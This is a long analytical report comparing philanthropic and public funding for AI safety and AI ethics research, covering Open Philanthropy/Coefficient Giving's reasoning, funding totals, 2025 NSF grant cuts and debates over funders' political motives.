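Muehlhauser used a simple calculation to show how the risk of harm affects a grant's value. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. On average it yields 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the same grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of no effect, the average falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

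The chance of harm can put a grant below the minimum benefit per dollar that a funder requires. If the limit were $40,000 per unit of benefit, for example, the grant would meet it only if the chance of harm were ignored. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm often had this result in practice, although in 2020 Open Philanthropy was still working out its minimum for grants of this kind.

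These doubts also apply to the policy work that Open Philanthropy did fund. Muehlhauser had encountered them more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research, and he suspected that even the governance work he admired usually carried some risk of harm. Open Philanthropy responded by choosing grants that seemed less likely to backfire, for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training, and for advice to governments. But his list of grants also includes the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which risked speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy was willing to take this kind of risk when it thought the potential benefit was large enough.

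Open Philanthropy's staff have also changed their view of regulation. In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, which would make premature rules more likely. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting detailed policy proposals, including rules that AI companies "could volunteer or be required to implement".

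Muehlhauser did not apply the idea of sign uncertainty to fairness research. A funder concerned with catastrophe would more probably object that an audit would have too small an effect than that it might do harm. An audit might lead to badly designed regulation, but it is hard to see many other ways in which measuring a product's errors could make a catastrophe more likely. In Muehlhauser's terms, a $1 million grant with a 5% chance of 100 units of benefit and no chance of harm yields 5 units on average, at $200,000 each. That is four times the cost per unit of his riskier grant, so a harmless project can easily be less cost-effective than one that might backfire.

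### The role of longtermism

Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that Open Philanthropy concentrated on transformative AI because its AI programme was part of its longtermist giving. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* explains how longtermism affects the ranking of problems. Governments and markets neglect people who are not yet born, because those people cannot vote or buy anything. There could also be a great many of them, since a million generations are still to come if humanity survives for another 100 million years with one generation per century.

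80,000 Hours compares two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people but lets civilisation recover and one that kills everyone. Someone who counts only people alive today will consider the second war about 1% worse, but a longtermist will consider it vastly worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. 80,000 Hours adds that if civilisation continues, people have a good chance of eventually solving problems such as poverty and disease. By the same reasoning, discrimination by AI systems is a serious harm that later generations could correct.

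That reasoning fails if the harm becomes permanent. 80,000 Hours counts lasting damage to the future as an existential risk even if nobody dies, and it ranks dictators' use of AI to concentrate power as one of the world's most pressing problems. A longtermist could therefore support research on surveillance or political exclusion, but would want to know whether the research made permanent oppression less likely.

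The longtermist premise strongly affects the scores. In 80,000 Hours' framework, cutting extinction risk by 0.1% scores the same for scale as curing cancer, and cutting it by 1% scores the same as ending extreme poverty. The charity calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and admits that its yardsticks are not fully up to date. It also tells readers with other values to define scale differently, which could easily reverse the ranking of two AI projects.

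Rejecting longtermism would not automatically lead effective altruists to fund AI ethics. One who cares only about people alive today would still compare an audit of American hiring software with medicine for malaria, a very demanding standard. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone can do about 100 times as much good by helping the world's poorest people as by working on social problems in rich countries. The estimate assumes that money goes about 20 times as far among people who are 20 times poorer, and that choosing the best health programmes multiplies the benefit by another five. Some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, while rich countries' health services will spend more than $1 million to save one.

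The comparison with global health also has limits. It mainly measures health and income, so it may leave out much of what people value in equal treatment or freedom from surveillance. One study can also influence a law or product that affects millions of people, and some AI ethics research concerns poor countries. 80,000 Hours accepts that people may have special obligations to their own country. But a supporter of AI ethics who wants money from effective altruists still has to answer both this comparison and the argument about future generations.

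### The role of short forecasts

The expected date of powerful AI also matters. If Karnofsky had thought in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI an Open Philanthropy focus area, but with lower priority. He considered a 20-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions grow slowly.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many other subjects. In 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on AGI because it now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Its staff would choose topics by asking how much the work would help AI go better, rather than "How AI-related is it?" Research on bias is obviously related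 to AI, but staff might still judge that it would help little.

An early date also makes longtermism less necessary, since people alive today would then be in danger. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that $1 billion in grants reduced the chance of human extinction within a few decades by one in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, compared with $3,000 per life for a good health charity. If the grants reduced the risk by only one in 100,000, each life would cost $12,500 and the health charity would be the better choice. Nobody can reliably measure such small changes in risk. So a funder can reject longtermism and still give priority to preventing catastrophe, but only if it is optimistic enough about what the grants achieve.

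The expectation that advanced AI will arrive soon has also led the funders to take more interest in current systems. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of that time. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and invited researchers to test the worst behaviour of existing models. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that AI might be able to do most office and other knowledge-work tasks within a few years. AI safety and AI ethics researchers can now study the same AI products at the same time.

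None of the 21 research areas in that call was about fairness. The areas included detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' goals and reading a model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to keeping AI systems of roughly human ability under control and to finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable ones. Its staff also gave a more practical reason for their choices, writing that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to identify objectively the most important research. Evaluators with a background in AI ethics might have drawn up a different list from the same principles.

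### More money and a wider scope in 2026

Neglectedness may soon be a weaker reason for concentrating on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but some funders expect the field to grow quickly. Announcing its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, EA Funds cited an estimate that new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give away. EA Funds expects much of the early spending to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI, and thinks the field will run short of organisations able to use the money. If it is right, donors will fund the best opportunities in AI safety sooner, and an extra dollar there will do less.

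Donors' intentions may keep a fund's scope narrow. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the outgoing managers were closing the fund because donors had trusted them to use the money for the purposes they gave it for. Managers of a pooled fund who came to value fairness research might feel unable to support it with money donated to prevent catastrophe.

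Coefficient Giving can widen its scope more easily because it runs several programmes. In June 2026 it invited proposals on how transformative AI could affect health and prosperity, particularly in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the expected budget at $10 million to $30 million. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) suggested projects such as tracking AI's effect on outsourcing jobs and ensuring that poor people can get medicines discovered with AI. She directed proposals primarily about catastrophic risk to a separate fund. Ten years earlier, Karnofsky had given low priority to the effects of automation on jobs and inequality, which now have their own call for proposals.

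AI ethics researchers could apply, and the call is open to work on rich countries. But Mousa wanted to know "who is helped, by how much, at what cost", and compared with what alternative. She was unlikely to fund research without a clear path to better health or economic outcomes. A study of biased hiring software might qualify if it could show that employers would change their practices and more people would find work as a result. A study whose main finding was that a system treated people unfairly would be harder to justify.

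## How much money does each field receive?

AI safety now receives far more philanthropic money than AI ethics research. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations have pledged half as much, over five years, for a much wider range of work on AI and society. Karnofsky may have been right in 2016 that the social harms of AI were somewhat less neglected than the risk of catastrophe. The balance has since changed, though when it changed depends on what counts as AI ethics.

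### Money for AI ethics

In January 2017 Omidyar Network announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI (*MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, 2017). According to GeekWire, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. The MIT Media Lab reported that the first $7.6 million went to nine organisations for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

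The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) puts the fund's total at $26 million for 2017 to 2022. Its list of donors omits Pallotta, which would explain the missing $1 million. With or without that $1 million, the fund was smaller than the $30 million Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI in 2017.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded fairness research more directly. NSF and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), and Amazon had no say in which projects received funding. The programme supported 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. In the programme's third year, NSF (2022) announced 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million.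 One team wanted speech recognition to work for a broader range of people, and another studied the risk scores that juvenile courts use.

A much larger pledge followed in November 2023, when the Ford Foundation and nine other funders announced more than $200 million for efforts to reduce AI harms and promote responsible use. They did not say over what period they would spend it, and they described the work as "ongoing", so the total may include grants they had already made. Some of the money was for holding AI companies accountable for bias, but the pledge also covered election disinformation, workers' rights, computer science education and uses of AI that improve people's lives.

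In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative covering democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. An audit of lending software could fit under security, where the MacArthur Foundation mentions automated credit decisions, but the same money also has to pay for protecting artists' work and improving the use of AI in schools. Six of the ten funders had also joined the $200 million pledge in 2023, and they did not say whether the $500 million includes any of that money. Adding the two totals could therefore count some grants twice.

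The organisations best known for research on present harms have received much smaller sums. By July 2023 Gebru's DAIR had raised $3.7 million in initial funding from five foundations, and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

### Money for AI safety

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

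The roughly $40 million technical call of 2025 is probably part of that year's $351 million, so the two should not be added together. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million under the call and was prepared to spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good proposals. The yearly totals may be too low because Coefficient Giving's description of them does not mention governance and policy, which it treats as one of the three main parts of its AI programme.

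AI companies and their founders are becoming important donors too. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in setting up the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation has much more to spend. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, and $25 billion in the longer term for curing diseases and "AI resilience".

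Only part of the resilience money is for AI safety research. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants on engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say how much each subject would receive.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder owned about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026) later put the company's value at $965 billion. If the founders' shares have not changed, the pledges would now be worth about $97 billion. These estimates cover future giving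 to any cause, including global health and politics, so they do not belong in a total for AI safety.

| Date | Field | Funder or programme | Amount | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2017 | Ethics | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | $27 million | Initial fund | Omidyar Network |
| 2021 | Ethics | NSF and Amazon fairness programme | About $20 million | Planned spending over three years | Nextgov |
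| 2022 | Ethics | Same programme, third year | Up to $9.5 million | Awards to 13 projects | NSF |
| Nov 2023 | Ethics, broadly defined | Ten foundations | Over $200 million | Joint pledge, no period given | Ford Foundation |
| Oct 2025 | Ethics, broadly defined | Humanity AI | $500 million | Five-year pledge | MacArthur Foundation |
| Late 2023 | Safety | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Total fund | Frontier Model Forum |
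| 2024 | Safety | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Commitments in the year | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Safety | Technical call | About $40 million | Planned spending over five months | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | Safety | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Commitments in the year | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Safety | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments in the year | Coefficient Giving |
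| 2026 | Partly safety | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants close to approval | Zaremba |

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Pledged money can take years to reach grantees. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the initiative's shared fund had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, which together make up 3.6% of the $500 million pledged. The foundations also make grants through their own programmes, so they may have spent much more, but outsiders cannot easily tell which of those grants count towards the pledge.

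Coefficient Giving's figures have a similar problem. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). About $1 billion of that is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends (The Next Web, 2026). Adding over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity takes the total past $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or scientific research. Berger's estimate may have been out of date, or he may have counted only the money due to be paid in 2026. Some grants, such as Redwood's and Epoch's, cover several years.

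Much of the money in both fields does not pay for research. Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR, which study the harms of AI, but also $500,000 each for Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and collective memory, and for the Pulitzer Center's support of journalists. The largest grant, $3 million, was for a project led by Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss AI. On the safety side, Coefficient Giving's totals include fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Anthropic also made a $20 million political donation to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

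"AI for good" is an even looser category. The Chronicle of Philanthropy discusses "ethical A.I." and "technology for good" together. Its examples include $125 million from Eric and Wendy Schmidt for AI research, $148 million from their organisation to help young scientists use AI, and $40 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to help non-profits use AI and data. That $313 million is more than the foundations pledged in November 2023, but most of it promotes the use of AI and does not fund research into its harms. The same is true of the $50 million for 163 community groups reported in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

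Some grants fit both fields. OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to help researchers measure the risks and benefits of AI for children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). OpenAI calls the subject safety, though an ethics researcher would call harm to a child who uses a chatbot a present harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track is existential-risk money that partly supports AI ethics.

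Company spending is mostly missing from these totals. Zaremba wrote that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in making their models safe, but he gave no figure. Companies also employ people to work on fairness. When a company pays for outside research, its share can be missing from the records too. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the agency's list of awards shows only NSF's part of each budget.

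Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity* reported an award of $392,994 to a University of Connecticut project on biased medical information. This is probably only NSF's share, because the joint programme's last call for proposals required budgets of at least $600,000.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Under a broad definition, AI ethics includes any foundation spending on the social effects of AI. If the ten foundations had spent their 2023 pledge of $200 million within a year, it would have exceeded Coefficient Giving's $168 million for AI safety in 2024. Spread over three years, the pledge would have been about $67 million a year, less than half of Coefficient Giving's total. So the claim that AI ethics was better funded could have been true in 2024, but nobody can confirm it without knowing when the foundations spent the money.

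That claim is much harder to defend for 2026. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety. Ignoring possible double counting, both joint pledges plus the Schmidt and McGovern money total just over $1 billion, but that money is spread over several years and many purposes. Coefficient Giving expects to match that total in a single year.

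A narrow definition of AI ethics includes only research on fairness, accountability and similar questions. The best comparison is between two open calls for research proposals. NSF (2021) expected to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 fairness projects in the last call of its programme with Amazon. Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research four years later was about five times as large.

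The 2017 ethics fund, the entire NSF and Amazon programme, the money that DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League had raised by 2023, and Humanity AI's first $8 million in awards add up to about $61 million. Resolution's safety grant alone is more than two and a half times that. The $61 million is not a total for the field, since it leaves out many university posts and individual foundation grants, but these would have to add about $100 million for the total to match Resolution's grant.

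If funders accept that extra money does less good as a field grows, the amounts each field now receives are a reason to favour narrowly defined AI ethics research over AI safety. A catastrophic-risk funder could reply that safety still has too little money for a problem of its size. That may be true, but the argument depends on how important the problem is.

### Public funding after the 2025 cuts

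In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, counted 402 cancelled awards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Two waves of cuts that month ended more than a thousand grants, NPR reported in WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency would not support projects with "more narrow impact limited to subgroups of people based on protected class", according to Eos. Fairness researchers often compare a system's errors between such groups.

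At least one project on bias in AI seems to have lost its grant. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. The newspaper does not name the university, but this was probably the Connecticut project, whose title and subject match.

None of these counts separates fairness research from the other cancelled work. A complete count may be difficult to make. According to Nextgov/FCW, an NSF staff union said it had learned of plans to remove the cancelled awards from the agency's public database.

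The NSF and Amazon programme had stopped taking applications in August 2021, well before the cuts. It announced its last projects in 2022, with awards lasting up to three years, so most of the teams had probably spent most of their money by April 2025. The cuts may have done more damage by limiting what researchers can apply for next. NSF's computing directorate told researchers in a 2025 newsletter that AI remained a key priority (NSF). Computer scientists could therefore still seek money for AI, but proposing to study unequal treatment had become much riskier. AERA, an association of education researchers, is challenging the cancellations in court, and the legal position was still unsettled when it surveyed researchers again about the continuing effects.

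The documented cuts weakened the claim that AI ethics is well funded, but growth in AI safety funding did far more to reverse it. The NSF and Amazon programme had cost about $7 million a year, half of it from Amazon. NSF also funded fairness research outside the programme, so the full public loss could be larger. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, however, rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, more than nine times the programme's budget for all years combined.

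### Money for independent audits

None of the funders' announcements gives a total for independent audits, in which outsiders test a product that people already use. The NSF and Amazon programme was for new computer science. NSF required a computer scientist to lead each project and asked every applicant to "show computational innovation". It welcomed new statistical methods for detecting bias in working systems. A team would have had a weaker case if it wanted to test more products with existing methods, as Buolamwini and Gebru might have done after *Gender Shades*. Most of the 13 projects that won in 2022 have titles about algorithms, training methods or theory.

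Foundations can pay for audits, but the organisations that carry them out have other work to fund. The Algorithmic Justice League's $1.9 million, for example, also had to support its advocacy. In Europe, competition for money is intense. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) records €2.4 million in new funding in 2025 and 325 proposals, the most the fund had ever received. Divided equally, that would be about €7,400 per proposal, though many of the proposals may have been weak or unrelated to audits. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, the main limit on expansion is staff time.

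Independent testing for dangerous capabilities has better prospects. Taylor named it one of the OpenAI Foundation's priorities, and according to Transformer, organisations that evaluate AI models will probably be among the main recipients of Anthropic employees' donations. But auditors who take money from the industry may lose the independence that makes their audits useful. METR, which tests advanced models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Auditors with similar rules, whether they study bias or catastrophic risk, cannot accept much of the new money, so they still depend on foundations, governments and donors with no ties to the industry.

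## Do funders avoid AI ethics to stay out of partisan politics?

There is little evidence that catastrophic-risk funders avoid AI ethics for political reasons. Critics nevertheless suspect two motives that do not appear in the funders' published criteria. Funders may fear losing conservative allies, because many people associate research on bias with the political left. They may also fear losing the respect of technical researchers, who might regard such research as politics rather than science.

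Some of the evidence comes from funders' public statements, and some from people who have depended on their money. Most of it comes from outsiders who guess at the funders' reasons from their grants. The clearest public statement about politics concerns Open Philanthropy's main donor, who did not want to fund some conservative projects.

### Reluctance about conservative policy groups

One critic in the AI safety community claimed on an online forum that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. The critic thought Moskovitz, an active Democrat, did not want to be associated with such work. The critic also feared that AI policy groups would avoid Republicans to protect their funding. The critic was an outsider who had inferred this from other people's accounts.

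As Republicans prepared to take control of the White House and Congress, Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance, responded to correct several misconceptions about the organisation's AI grants. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his organisation supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in AI governance were left of centre, so he considered work that reached conservatives especially urgent. His team regularly recommended such projects to several donors.

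A reader asked whether Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures was one of those donors. Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than the critic had claimed, and that Good Ventures supported groups that worked with Republicans. He wrote that other donors had millions of dollars for right-of-centre projects, but that his team had found few good enough. The critic replied that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, so other donors could not make up for its reluctance. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team.

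A weaker form of the critic's claim is therefore on record, but it conflicts with the idea that the donor avoided fairness research to please conservatives. Such a donor would be unlikely to turn away conservative policy groups. The donor may instead have disliked open partisanship on either side, which would fit the evidence better. But Muehlhauser did not mention fairness research, and he warned that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy rejected a proposal were wrong.

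Moskovitz has come closer to describing a motive beyond cost-effectiveness. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Moskovitz then said publicly that some grants burdened the effective altruism movement as well as him and Tuna. Research on the possible sentience of digital minds, for example, could lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He objected when readers described this as a concern about public relations, because he also meant the energy it took to make and defend such decisions.

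Moskovitz's example was a subject many people find strange, not one they associate with the left. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith in 2026 that "being weird is a cost", although he thought philanthropy should often accept it. By that standard, fairness research is safe, since long-established foundations such as Ford and MacArthur already fund it.

### Standing with technical researchers

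The evidence for the second motive is even weaker. Neither Muehlhauser nor Moskovitz mentioned it in these exchanges, and it seems to rest entirely on inference by outsiders. In the early years, AI safety needed respectability more than fairness research did. Berger recalled that people found Open Philanthropy's interest in AI safety "really weird" about ten years earlier. Fairness research had a better claim to be ordinary computer science. The National Science Foundation funded it as such, and some of the Future of Life Institute's own grantees helped run a conference that covered it. Associating with fairness research might well have improved the funders' standing.

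Reluctance to fund advocacy more plausibly explains some of the missing grants. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain about which AI risks were worst and how to reduce them, so it had spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research, and less on campaigns for particular measures. The Algorithmic Justice League's advocacy would have made it an awkward fit whatever its politics. But this does not explain why the funders passed over fairness research that involved no campaigning.

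### The criminal-justice programme as a test

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund left-associated groups outside AI. Its *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* puts the programme's spending at more than $130 million over six years. The recipients included the racial-justice group Color Of Change, which received $1 million in 2017. Tuna gave the group another $200,000 that year, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors. Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 for Law For Black Lives, partly to maintain "alignment between the Movement for Black Lives and key decarceral strategies" (strategies to reduce imprisonment).

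These grants count against the idea that the organisation avoided left-associated causes as such, but the comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy chose criminal justice partly for its appeal to both parties. Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) noted that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007, and that strained state budgets and falling crime had created what several advisers called a "unique moment". A memo by Open Philanthropy (2014) describes a wave of conservative interest in "what has traditionally been a solely liberal cause" and mentions a partnership between Van Jones, a progressive activist, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican leader. Karnofsky wrote that the cause's "unusual political tractability" had attracted him and his colleagues.

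Conservative groups received some of the money. Fox News reported that the American Conservative Union got $612,000, less than half of 1% of the programme's total. So Open Philanthropy would support groups on the left if it thought their cause could win support on the right. Its staff may have seen no chance of such support for AI fairness.

*A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* considers several other explanations for the programme, including a sincere wish to learn about policy work, the donors' own preferences and the social awkwardness of stopping. It reaches no firm conclusion, and its suggestions about motive are again an outsider's inferences. But if the donors were drawn to criminal justice by their own preferences, aversion to the left is an even less likely reason for the absence of fairness research from their funding.

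Open Philanthropy said it ended its criminal justice reform programme in 2021 because GiveWell's top charities could do more good per dollar than programmes for citizens of wealthy countries, a reason unrelated to party politics. It still considered criminal justice reform important and "broadly underfunded", and it moved the programme's staff into a new organisation, Just Impact. It eventually recommended $52 million over three and a half years to launch Just Impact. The same comparison counts against AI ethics research in rich countries, whatever its politics.

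### Did the programme fund work on algorithms?

American courts use pretrial risk-assessment tools to predict from data whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Open Philanthropy's staff were initially hopeful about related methods. Their 2014 write-up listed "improved risk assessment" as one way to strengthen probation and parole, and so imprison fewer people without increasing crime.

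Many civil-rights groups came to see the pretrial tools as a threat. In 2018, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights announced a joint statement against replacing money bail with algorithms (*More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*). That December, the Leadership Conference, Color Of Change and the Media Mobilizing Project, which all received money from Open Philanthropy at some point, joined the AI Now Institute and others in writing to California's Judicial Council. They argued that the council must substantially modify its proposed rules (AI Now Institute, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40*, 2018).

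The closest Open Philanthropy is known to have come to funding work on algorithmic fairness was a $200,000 grant to the Leadership Conference in the same month. The grant was for advocacy on federal criminal-justice policy, but Open Philanthropy noted in its description that the group "has taken a strong position on risk assessment". The money paid for staff time and overhead, so some of it may have supported that position. By contrast, Open Philanthropy recommended the Media Mobilizing Project's $140,000 for a coalition that wanted Philadelphia's district attorney to reduce imprisonment.

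Other funders paid for research on the tools themselves. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI Initiative Partnering with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group* announced $300,000 for Kristian Lum and her colleagues to examine the assumptions behind existing studies of risk assessment. In June 2019 the Ford Foundation approved $125,000 for the same group to test the widely known Public Safety Assessment. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made a comparable research grant. Its criminal-justice programme supported some opponents of these tools, but mainly for other work.

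### Government moves against work on bias

Since 2025, governments have given AI organisations a stronger reason to avoid work on fairness. On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

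The government denied that this was a change. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He pointed out that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. A spokesperson told UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the AI Security Institute. Even if the staff's work stayed the same, ministers evidently saw an advantage in announcing that it did not cover bias.

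The US government went further. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It presented diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that could distort a model's answers. On the same day, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, climate change and DEI from its guidance on managing AI risk. A month earlier the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both countries kept a government body that tests AI for security risks, so researchers who described their work as security had a better chance of official support than those who described it as fairness.

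It is less clear that catastrophic-risk funders changed their grants in response. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its Fairness Track, under that name, for its 2025 and 2026 rounds. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on health and prosperity extended its AI work further into jobs and poverty. Muehlhauser's team had spent years looking for right-of-centre projects before the new administration took office. The events of 2025 also cannot explain why the Future of Life Institute funded no research on discrimination in 2015 or 2018.

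The way Coefficient Giving now describes its old criminal-justice grants is a clearer sign of political caution. When Fox News criticised the grants in 2026, a spokesperson replied that they were meant to "improve public safety, reduce government spending, and keep families together". The spokesperson also mentioned the American Conservative Union and the First Step Act, a criminal-justice law that Trump signed in 2018. Open Philanthropy's staff had already discussed public safety and the cost of prisons in 2014, so this justification was not new. But the spokesperson left out the racial-justice aims of grants such as the one to Law For Black Lives.

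Avoiding fairness research has not protected the funders from attacks by the right. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, accuses AI safety donors of channelling money to left-of-centre causes. The donors have yet to give most of the $43 billion, which apparently includes the Anthropic founders' pledges to causes of any kind.

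The Fox News story shows that a grant associated with the left can become a liability years later. This gives funders a reason to be careful now, but it is not evidence that the same worry shaped their choices a decade ago.

### The credibility lost by avoiding present harms

Funders may also have lost potential allies by avoiding work on present harms. Muehlhauser has called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the worst AI risks, and civil-rights groups could have helped to build that will. The Leadership Conference works with more than 200 organisations, and the groups behind the 2018 statement on risk assessment described themselves as representing millions of people affected by mass incarceration. Open Philanthropy already knew some of these groups through its criminal-justice grants. Funding their work on algorithms might have given them a reason to listen when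 Open Philanthropy's AI staff warned of catastrophe.

The same argument applies to voters and the legislators who answer to them. Fortune described AI as one of the least trusted modern technologies and linked the distrust to worries about jobs, privacy and the economy. People with those worries may give little attention to an organisation that seems interested only in disasters that have not happened.

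This argument is plausible, but it also rests mostly on inference. Another commentator in the AI safety community complained that Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation among policymakers and journalists despite its efforts to avoid controversy. The commentator blamed conflicts of interest, a lack of openness and dependence on one billionaire, and did not mention neglect of present harms. A visible alliance with civil-rights groups could also have made it harder to win Republican votes for AI rules. That risk was probably smaller in the mid-2010s, when the same groups were working with conservatives on prisons, than after 2025.

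### Why the motive is hard to establish

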